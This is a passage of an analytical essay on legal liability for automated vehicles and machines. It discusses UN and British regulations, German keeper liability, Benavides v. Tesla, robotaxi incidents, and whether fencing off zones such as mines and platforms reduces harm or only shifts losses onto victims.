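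An operational design domain limits where an automated shuttle may drive, but it doesn't restrict the public. A pedestrian on the shuttle's route is in a shared space and has the same rights as before the shuttle arrived. If the shuttle turns down a street outside its domain, people on that street still have a right to be there.

A change in conditions can also put a system outside its domain. If a system is designed for dry motorways, it is outside its domain once rain starts, even though the car hasn't left its lane, and nobody at the roadside can see that this has happened.

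### A system for roads without pedestrians

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157*, which took effect in January 2021, allows approval of automated lane keeping systems only if they are restricted to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between opposing directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. These systems steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without the driver's input. The original text also limited them to 60 kilometres per hour, but later amendments raised the limit to 130.

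If the road stops meeting the regulation's conditions, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over, and it must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation therefore relies on a legal ban to keep pedestrians off the road and on an operating rule to prevent the system from being used on other roads.

Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour, even though pedestrians are banned from the road. Under the nineteenth-century railway cases, the ban would have meant there was no such duty. The crew did not have to look out for Sheehan because he had no right to be on the track. The regulation also requires the system to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 28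 metres to stop, which leaves about 18 metres, or roughly one second, for the system to detect the pedestrian and react.

A pedestrian hit on a motorway could therefore argue that the car failed a test designed to protect people in that position. A court would probably still reduce the award because the pedestrian shouldn't have been there. The test is fairly narrow, since it assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the car would hit the pedestrian near the middle of its front. In situations without a specific test, the system has to do as well as a competent and careful human driver.

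### A UN regulation for other roads

In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first of their kind. They come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members generally recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

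The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which is too early for this regulation. The global text doesn't automatically change any country's law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations.

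Regulation 157 sets the same road conditions for every maker. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, each maker instead describes its system's operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather and other road users. A maker can therefore seek approval for a street full of pedestrians if it presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk there. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules cover buses and trucks as well as cars, and rely more on checking the maker's safety management and monitoring vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

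An injured pedestrian may find it harder to prove a breach of these rules, because the draft has no numerical performance limits. But the maker will have described in writing which road users it expected its vehicle to meet. If the maker listed pedestrians, it can hardly argue that it could not foresee meeting one. The vehicle must also store safety data, which could help show what its sensors detected.

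Regulation 157 will remain available alongside the new regulation. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) exempts lane keeping systems that already have approval under the new regulation.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

UN approval doesn't determine who pays after a crash. In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation, while the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers where vehicles may drive themselves and who is accountable to the authorities for them.

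Under the 2018 Act, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself "on a road or other public place", its insurer is liable. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame. It can then claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the car's maker, and the two companies can argue about the software without involving the victim.

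The 2018 Act covers only vehicles on a government list, which is limited to those that may lawfully drive themselves on roads or in other public places in at least some circumstances. Penningtons' *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 becomes law* gives the example of a farm vehicle that runs itself up and down a private field, which the Act excludes. The Act also excludes a tractor that may drive itself only inside a freight yard. If the tractor hits a woman cutting through the yard, she can't claim under the Act. If it breaks through the fence and hits a cyclist on a public road, he can't either. He would have to prove negligence or a defect, which he wouldn't have to do if a listed car had hit him there.

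Under the 2024 Act, the government must assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances, and the authorisation must specify them. The locations may include places other than roads. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company of good repute and financial standing that is responsible for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

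The *user-in-charge* is a person who is in a position to take control while the system drives. They generally commit no offence if, for example, the car runs a red light, but they can be prosecuted if they ignore a request to take over and the time allowed has passed. If the system is working outside its authorised locations, they lose this immunity only if they deliberately interfered with the equipment to make it do so, or knew that someone else had. Merely switching the system on in the wrong place does not remove it. This is sensible because the company can program the car to check its location, whereas the user may not know where the authorisation ends.

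The immunity covers criminal offences, not damages. The 2018 Act's definition of "driving itself" could cause a problem for victims outside the authorised locations, because its original wording covers only a vehicle that does not need an individual to monitor it. An insurer might argue that a car in the wrong place does need monitoring, so the Act doesn't apply. A court should be reluctant to accept this, since it would deprive a pedestrian of a simple claim because the car had gone where it shouldn't.

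The 2018 Act is already in force, but in June 2026 the official text still marked the 2024 Act's provisions on authorisation and users-in-charge as not yet in force. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026) predicts that the 2024 Act will come fully into force from late 2027. Most of its rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

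London's first robotaxi service did not use this permit route. Its cars use technology from the British company Wayve and carry Uber passengers under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A driverless taxi service would also need local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility.

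### Germany: the keeper pays

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, usually the person or business that runs it, strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation. Only force majeure releases the keeper. A pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the award, but normally not if the pedestrian is under ten. Strict liability for death and injury is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

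Since July 2021, the Act has also allowed driverless vehicles to operate on public roads in defined areas. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the operating area. A human technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and authorise certain manoeuvres.

The operating area limits where the vehicle may drive, but the keeper's strict liability also applies outside it. If a driverless shuttle leaves its approved route and hits someone, the keeper is still liable, and the breach may help the victim establish fault and recover more than the cap. German courts also apply the keeper's liability on private land, so the woman in the freight yard would have a much easier claim in Germany than in Britain, provided the tractor was fast enough for strict liability to apply.

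The Act exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometres per hour. The 2021 reform removed this exemption for vehicles with an approved type of autonomous driving function while they are driving autonomously. The change protects pedestrians from a slow shuttle on a public route, but it may not cover a slow tractor in a private yard, because the reform's operating areas are public roads.

### Benavides v. Tesla

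On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

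Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. One of their main arguments was that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering function was meant for controlled-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps. McGee was on an ordinary road that ended at a junction with a stop sign. Tesla could have used the car's location to block Autopilot there, but left it to drivers to follow the manual. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash on a Florida highway, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

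Tesla blamed McGee. He had admitted that he wasn't watching the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla also argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, and put no blame on the couple beside the SUV. It assessed the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

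The limit in Tesla's manual was evidence against Tesla, just as the wall between Prodomax's robots was evidence against Prodomax. The limit showed that Tesla knew Autopilot was unsuitable for some roads, and Tesla could easily foresee that drivers would use it there anyway if the car let them.

Causation is the weaker part of the claim. McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot and crashed anyway. But he testified that he had trusted the technology too much. If that trust was why he looked away, blocking Autopilot on that road could have prevented the crash. Assigning him two-thirds of the blame seems a reasonable response to this uncertainty.

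Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla made its first attempt to overturn the verdict later in August 2025. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

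On 9 July, the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to overturn the verdict, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed its own brief supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want a reversal. If the court upholds liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the losses.

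The Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt vehicle features that are not standard in the industry. The concern is reasonable because a jury that knows how an accident happened can nearly always think of a feature that would have prevented it. But General Motors had limited its Super Cruise system to mapped, divided highways since 2017, so the technology was available even if few cars had it. And the plaintiffs wanted the car to enforce the limit in Tesla's own manual, not somebody else's view of where Autopilot was safe.

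Drivers also learn what a system can do from its name and advertising. Britain is restricting the terms companies may use to market vehicles that are not officially authorised to drive themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* gives 7 January 2027 as the start date.

### Driverless taxis on shared streets

Operators can use software to keep a robotaxi inside its service area, so it is less likely than McGee's car to drive itself on the wrong kind of road. But the service area is usually a city, where the robotaxi constantly encounters pedestrians.

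On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

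Cruise might have had a good defence to a claim for the first impact, since the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. Its defence for the dragging was much weaker. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally stay stopped until they knew where the person was, and neither the other motorist nor the woman influenced whether the robotaxi moved again. The press reported that she settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million.

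California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

In two 2026 accidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, another driver also hit the pedestrian first. In Los Angeles in July, according to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Dallas in August, according to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died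 (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). These accounts give little reason to blame the Waymo in either case.

The Dallas accident shows how much the basis of liability matters in a shared space. In most American states, the man's family would need evidence of carelessness or a defect to recover anything from Waymo. Under Britain's 2018 Act, they would have to show that the automated vehicle at least partly caused the accident. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper would probably be liable, because another motorist's bad driving doesn't normally count as force majeure. French law requires only that the vehicle was involved. The family might also have a claim against the other driver in any of these countries, but a robotaxi company is more likely to be able to pay.

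On 23 January 2026, a Waymo automated car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

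The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school and the time of day. Waymo's comparison only partly answers that question, because it concerns how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car at 10 miles per hour needs about a third of the distance it needs at 17.

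American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which temporarily closes the road to vehicles so that children can cross. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also covers the investigation.

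Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. If one of its cars did hit a child beside a stopped bus, the traffic violation could itself establish negligence in some states. The recall would also make it hard for Waymo to deny knowing about the problem.

### Ordering vehicles out

Officials in California can now close an area to automated vehicles at short notice. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can send a company an electronic order covering a particular area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. This power is part of the rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most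 significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The emergency response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, enough to clear a few blocks unless a fire engine or a crowd is in the way. Companies must also give emergency workers a two-way link for reaching the company within 30 seconds and a way to override the vehicle manually.

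An order that excludes automated vehicles from an area doesn't make the people there intruders. If a robotaxi is still driving there ten minutes after the order and hits a firefighter, the company can't argue that the firefighter should have kept clear of its operating zone, because the order had removed the area from that zone. The California DMV's rules cover the company's permit, not damages. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the DMV as warning of permit restrictions or suspension.

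The firefighter could still use the breach as evidence of negligence. The DMV says these orders are meant to limit conflicts with automated vehicles during emergencies, so they clearly protect emergency workers. A resident hit while walking home through the same streets would have a slightly harder argument. The company might cite *Toomey*, where the court held that a law requiring trains to whistle at crossings protected only people using the crossing. But the resident, unlike Toomey's son, would be on a public street, and the company's car, not the resident, would lack permission to be there.

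## Does emptying a zone reduce liability? The argument tested

California's emergency orders send automated vehicles away from people. Operators more often do the reverse and keep people away from the machines, partly because they expect to pay less if something goes wrong. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. If an operator closes a zone, fewer people come near the machine, so it injures fewer of them.
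2. The people who still go in could have avoided the accident more easily than anyone else.
3. They should therefore bear more of the loss.
4. The operator's liability therefore falls, and society is better off.

An operator's liability can fall because fewer people get hurt or because the people who get hurt recover less compensation. In the second case, the loss has only moved from the operator to the victims. The fourth premise tends not to distinguish between the two cases.

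### Platform doors

Underground railways provide the best evidence on the first premise. Many have fitted their platforms with screen doors, which open only when a train has stopped. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides* (2016) used monthly records from 121 stations in the Seoul area between 2003 and 2012. It estimates that the doors reduced deaths by suicide by 89 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 97 percent. Doors that reached the ceiling eliminated these deaths, while lower doors worked less well.

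A study of Tokyo is more useful for liability because it covers personal injury accidents in general. In *Assessing the potential of half-height platform screen doors to prevent personal injury*, Okada and Oshima (2025) estimated from 2002 to 2018 records that the doors cut platform accidents by 93.1 percent and prevented nearly all the fatal ones.

The Seoul data came from a single operator, so some of the deaths may have moved to other lines. But the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that in Hong Kong, the five-year average number of suicides fell by 59.9 percent after platform doors were installed, without a significant shift to platforms that had none. Seoul had a larger drop, from an average of 37.1 deaths a year to 0.4, according to Asia Business Daily's *20 Years of Seoul Subway Platform Screen Doors Installation*. That is a simple before-and-after comparison,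 though, and other things may have changed over the same years.

The tracks were presumably off limits before the doors were installed, so these studies show roughly how much a barrier adds to a prohibition, and the effect is large.

Detection may achieve part of this without closing off any area. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* concerns the Stockholm metro, where cameras are used to detect people at risk. It still describes platform doors as the measure with the strongest evidence.

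### Driverless mines

The evidence from mines is less clear. Mines are already closed to the public, and automation also removes the drivers from the trucks. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. It also reports that the rate of truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks.

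Their source for this is Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, who analysed 998 incidents. But the study's summary gives a much less impressive figure. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, only about 11 percent fewer than the average of 968 for trucks with drivers.

The 90 percent fall covers the whole site over time, so it includes anything else that improved as the mine gained experience. The 11 percent gap compares the two kinds of truck, but it is a five-year average, so it could understate a large improvement towards the end. BHP has also said that Jimblebar had 75 percent fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks (AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*). That figure compares different mines and comes from a company explaining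 its own investment. Collisions probably fell substantially, but it is much less certain that incidents of every kind did.

Pascoe and colleagues found that without drivers, the most common type of hazard also changed, from the driver's awareness to the condition of the road.

An incident rate also doesn't reflect the main benefit of an empty cab, which is that there is no driver in it to injure. In one case that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, lightning struck a driverless truck, a tyre exploded and the blast damaged the cab, but nobody was hurt. Even if driverless trucks had as many incidents as trucks with drivers, they would probably injure fewer people. The first premise is therefore well supported, provided that something actually keeps people away.

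### The people who are still inside

A driverless mine still has people in it, driving water carts, graders and light vehicles. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues read 53 official summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, someone drove a manned vehicle into a truck's planned path, and seven of those ended in a collision. (The regulator publishes these summaries to alert the industry, so they don't show how often such things happen.)

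One incident fits the second premise well. A driverless truck was turning at an intersection when a light vehicle came the other way. The truck stopped, and the light vehicle's driver carried on through the intersection, passing less than 10 metres in front of it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. The driver could easily have avoided the danger by giving way, as the mine's rules required.

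A night-shift collision in 2014 doesn't fit the argument. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's route but was not fully aware of that route, and the truck, travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour, could not stop in time. The driver could have studied the screen more closely, but the mine could have prevented the confusion by marking the intersection before sending trucks through it.

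In another case, two workers had even less control, because their employer needed them to be there. A communications trailer failed, and two driverless trucks stopped, as they should when they lose their connection. The mine sent the workers to recover the trucks by hand, and both trucks drove forward as the workers tried to climb aboard (WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*).

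This is a general problem for the argument, because the more fully the first premise holds, the weaker the second becomes. A good fence stops adults who want a short cut and could easily go round. The people who still get hurt are more likely to be technicians, small children who find a gap, or people who don't understand what the fence is for. The operator can't assume that these people were careless.

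### Care and activity

The third premise links who should pay for the harm to who could have avoided it. Economists connect the two because people who must bear a loss will try to prevent it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, worked out how far this incentive extends by separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do.

In his model, someone carries on a dangerous activity at level *y* with care *x*. A haulage company's activity level might be the number of hours its tractor runs, and its care might include sensors and a low speed. The company's benefit, after the cost of care, is *a(x, y)*. Each unit of activity causes an expected loss of *l(x)*, which falls as care increases. The best outcome for society maximises

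*a(x, y) − y × l(x)*.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the losses it causes, so it maximises the same expression and chooses the right amount of both care and activity. Under negligence, it pays nothing as long as it takes due care, so it takes due care but ignores the remaining losses when deciding how much to run its machines. Suppose that another thousand hours would earn the company $300 and cause $500 of expected harm even with due care. The company would run those hours under negligence but not under strict liability.

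A pedestrian can also affect the risk, by crossing more carefully or less often, which the argument so far has left out. The company will choose the right number of hours, and the pedestrian the right number of crossings, only if each bears the whole loss. They can't both do so, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can get everyone's behaviour right.

He calls the choice between the usual rules one of "the lesser of two evils". Strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, works better when reducing driving matters more than reducing walking, and negligence works better when the reverse is true.

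This gives the third premise some support in the freight yard. The woman's short cut saves her only a few minutes, and she can take the street instead, so discouraging her does little harm. It gives much less support in Albany, where Matze lost his leg on his way home from work at a place where people regularly crossed the railway. Discouraging people from crossing does a lot of harm if a whole neighbourhood has no good way round.

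Workers also differ from strangers in the model. If workers know exactly how dangerous each employer is, they can demand higher wages from the dangerous ones, so even an employer with no liability has a reason to be careful. If they know only the average danger in the industry, an employer that improves its safety gets no advantage in hiring and loses that reason. Wanda Holbrook may have known that robots can kill, but she could hardly have known that a part shifting by four millimetres would bring another robot into her zone. A technician's choice to take the job is therefore a weak reason to make the technician bear the loss.

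The model assumes that courts cost nothing and can judge care accurately, and it ignores whether the loss falls on a rich company or a poor family. It also doesn't fit young children, since a six-year-old won't decide how often to cross a railway based on his chances of recovering damages. More recently, Shavell (2024) has stressed another advantage of strict liability. It encourages precautions that a court couldn't easily police, such as a construction firm replacing an old crane with a safer one. A court can see whether a yard has a fence, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the company should have bought a lighter tractor or stopped work at dusk.

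### Risks that run one way

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that courts should decide such cases by looking at the risks the two parties impose on each other, rather than by asking which rule would produce the best results for society. Under his principle, victims have a right to recover for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they create themselves.

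Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot should have to pay for a collision only if they flew negligently or created some other abnormal risk. A house doesn't endanger the aircraft above it, so if a plane crashes into the house, the homeowner should recover without proving negligence. Fletcher explained *Rylands* in the same way and thought the owner of the flooded mine would have lost if the reservoir had been in textile country, surrounded by other people's mills and dams.

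Fletcher's view rests on an idea of equal security. Everyone has to accept the ordinary risks of living among other people but can claim compensation for extra ones, even though the activity that creates them may be worth allowing. He also accepted excuses, such as a danger the defendant couldn't have known about.

A person on foot poses almost no danger to a yard tractor, and removing the driver makes the risk even more one-sided, because nobody is left on board to get hurt. This also happens on a public road. Two human drivers endanger each other, but if an empty driverless truck replaces one of them, the remaining driver could be killed and could only damage the truck. Fletcher's principle therefore points towards more liability for driverless machines, and a fence doesn't change which side is in danger.

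His account fits intruders poorly, though. He explained the defence of contributory negligence by saying that a careless victim imposes an excessive risk on the defendant, which makes the risks reciprocal again. But the woman in the yard mostly endangers herself, so her carelessness would not make the risks reciprocal. If a court followed the principle strictly, even someone who had climbed a good fence for fun might have a full claim, which seems too generous.

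Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that Fletcher's principle has no convincing moral basis. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. These suit the yard case better than Fletcher's principle does. The woman could have taken the street, which counts against her. The company earns money from the tractor while she gets nothing from it, which counts against the company. In the technician's case, both considerations favour holding the company liable.

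So the third premise holds for an adult who understood the danger and had a reasonable alternative. It doesn't justify reducing a person's compensation just because they were inside the fence.

### A sign or a fence

The fourth premise is plainly true in one situation, when the same party is on both sides of an accident in a closed environment. Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that liability then disappears because nobody can sue themselves. In February 2019, a driverless truck at an Australian mine stopped after losing its wireless connection, then reversed into another driverless truck parked behind it. If the mining company owned both trucks, it had no one to pay or claim from, but it bore the whole loss and so had a strong reason to prevent a repeat.

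If a person might be behind the truck, the operator does not automatically bear the whole loss. The share it bears depends on the law and affects which precautions it will buy.

Take a yard where an accident would cost $2 million. If the yard is open, there are 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years. A warning sign costs $1,000 a year and reduces the rate to 0.015. A fence costs $15,000 a year and reduces it to 0.002. The last two columns of the table show what the operator pays, including the sign or fence, if the law makes it cover 20 percent or 90 percent of intruders' losses. (Twenty percent is what Uddin recovered.)

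| | Expected harm a year | Total cost a year | Operator pays at 20% | Operator pays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open yard | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $36,000 |
| Sign | $30,000 | $31,000 | $7,000 | $28,000 |
| Fence | $4,000 | $19,000 | $15,800 | $18,600 |

The fence is the best choice for society, but an operator will choose whichever option is cheapest for itself. That is the fence if it pays 90 percent of accident losses, and a sign if it pays 20 percent.

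If the operator's share is *s*, it pays $1,000 + $30,000*s* with the sign and $15,000 + $4,000*s* with the fence. The fence is cheaper for the operator only when *s* is above about 54 percent. Below 10 percent, the operator saves money by buying neither. Under the old railway rule, the company usually owed trespassers nothing, so it would have had no financial reason to put up a sign or a fence at this yard.

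The sign benefits the operator more if it also changes the law that applies. Suppose people were free to walk through the yard, and the operator had to pay 90 percent of their losses. The operator then puts up a sign forbidding entry, which makes anyone who enters a trespasser and reduces the share it must pay to 20 percent. Accidents fall by a quarter, but the operator's expected liability falls by 83 percent, from $36,000 to $6,000. After paying for the sign, it is $29,000 a year better off. Only $9,000 of this is a gain to society, and the other $20,000 is extra loss that injured people now bear themselves.

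A prohibition without a barrier can therefore reduce liability much more than it reduces harm. In this example the sign is still better than nothing, and it would be the best choice if a fence cost more than $27,000 a year. A railway with hundreds of miles of empty track could easily be in that position. But an operator that bears only a small share of the losses will choose the sign even if the fence costs less.

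### Supplying the missing incentive

One solution is to reduce the operator's share only if it builds the fence. China's article 1243 does something similar by making the manager prove that it took sufficient safety measures. If the operator in the example paid 90 percent without a fence and 20 percent with one, the sign would cost it $28,000 and the fence $15,800, so it would build the fence. Accidents and liability would then both fall, making the fourth premise true in both respects.

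An ordinary negligence rule helps only a little. If an operator with a fence owes nothing and one without a fence pays its share, the operator will switch to the fence once its share reaches about 47 percent, instead of 54. If comparative fault has already cut that share to 20 percent, the operator will still prefer to be negligent and pay.

A fine could make the fence less expensive for the operator than the sign. At a 20 percent share, the fence costs the operator $8,800 a year more, so the expected fine for having no fence must exceed that amount. If inspectors catch an unfenced yard once in ten years on average, each fine must exceed $88,000. Michigan regulators proposed a fine of $7,000 after Holbrook's death. Fines of that size will not persuade many companies to spend $15,000 a year, although the risk of an inspector closing the site might.

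Shavell also mentions taxing the dangerous activity itself. The victim bears the loss, so he has a reason to stay away, and the injurer pays the state, so he has a reason to do less. Shavell proved that no liability rule can correct both sides' behaviour, but a tax can, because the injurer's payment doesn't go to the victim. In the fenced yard, an operator with a 20 percent share ignores $3,200 of the remaining harm each year. If the tractor runs for 2,000 hours a year, a tax of $1.60 an hour would charge the operator for that amount.

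A serious drawback of fines and taxes is that the injured person receives none of the money. A state that relies on them needs another way to support people who are badly hurt. Without one, it will get the right number of fences but leave the people who are still injured to bear most of their losses.

### Who pays for an empty street?

The table omits the cost of the detour to people who used to walk through the yard. Suppose 40 people a day made that trip on 250 days a year, and the fence adds five minutes to each trip, or about 833 hours a year in total. If they value their time at $15 an hour, the detour costs them $12,500 a year, slightly more than the $12,000 society gains by choosing the fence over the sign. A fenced footpath along the edge of the yard might be better than either.

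The haulage company has at least bought the right to keep people off its land, which a company running vehicles on a public street has not. Epstein separates the rules of the road, which he compares to a system of property rights, from liability for breaking them. He thinks the rules should change with technology and liability should stay much the same. But changing the rules can change who pays even if liability law stays the same, because a pedestrian who enters a road newly closed to pedestrians becomes the one who broke the rules.

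American cities made that change in the early twentieth century. Pedestrians, wagons and streetcars had mixed freely on city streets, and some cities required someone with a flag to walk ahead of a car, according to City Observatory's *Rules of the road*. The historian Peter Norton has described what followed. As cars killed more and more pedestrians, the public mostly blamed drivers. In 1923, campaigners in Cincinnati forced a vote on fitting cars with devices that limited them to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs fought the measure, and it lost. Motoring groups also popularised the word "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for an ignorant person from the countryside) and pressed for laws restricting where people could cross. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and other cities copied them.

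Like the sign in the example, a jaywalking law costs very little and doesn't physically stop anyone, but it lets a driver argue that the pedestrian was at fault. Such laws may also have saved lives, since cars were getting faster and crossing between them was becoming more dangerous. Norton's history shows who wanted these laws, but that isn't enough to show that the laws were wrong.

Some places have since loosened these laws. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking. Since 2023, California has let police stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the signal in 2024, though pedestrians who do so don't have the right of way. These changes mainly concern police and penalties, so an insurer can still argue that an injured pedestrian was careless, but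 the argument is weaker if its only evidence is that the pedestrian crossed in the middle of the block.

Some ideas for automated cars go much further. In 2019, the New York Times reported that a car industry official had suggested gates at street corners that would open periodically to let pedestrians cross (Streetsblog's *Autonomous Car Industry’s Frightening Vision for Cities*). The newspaper's writer thought this very unlikely. Streetsblog strongly objected to the idea and asked why the cars couldn't just stop.

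Results from platform doors suggest that a physical barrier would prevent far more deaths than a rule about where to cross, and railways already use gates at level crossings. But a gate at the corner only works if a fence runs along the rest of the kerb, and that fence would block people's way to shops, parked cars and bus stops. A metro platform has one edge and a train every few minutes, so closing it off barely inconveniences passengers. Fencing off the road in a shopping street would inconvenience pedestrians far more, mostly for the benefit of people in cars.

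Lanes reserved for automated vehicles are more realistic. The writer Jerry Kaplan suggested starting with existing carpool lanes, or with certain roads at certain times. Automated cars would not have to predict human drivers there, and on a motorway pedestrians would lose no access because they are already banned. The company Cavnue has worked on such a corridor between Detroit and Ann Arbor, Michigan. According to an extract in Urgent Communications' *Robot-only roads face costs and limited benefits*, the human factors engineer Michael Clamann told TU-Automotive, a car industry publication, that a separate road system would be "prohibitively expensive". He also said that automated vehicles would still mix with other traffic where they joined and left it.

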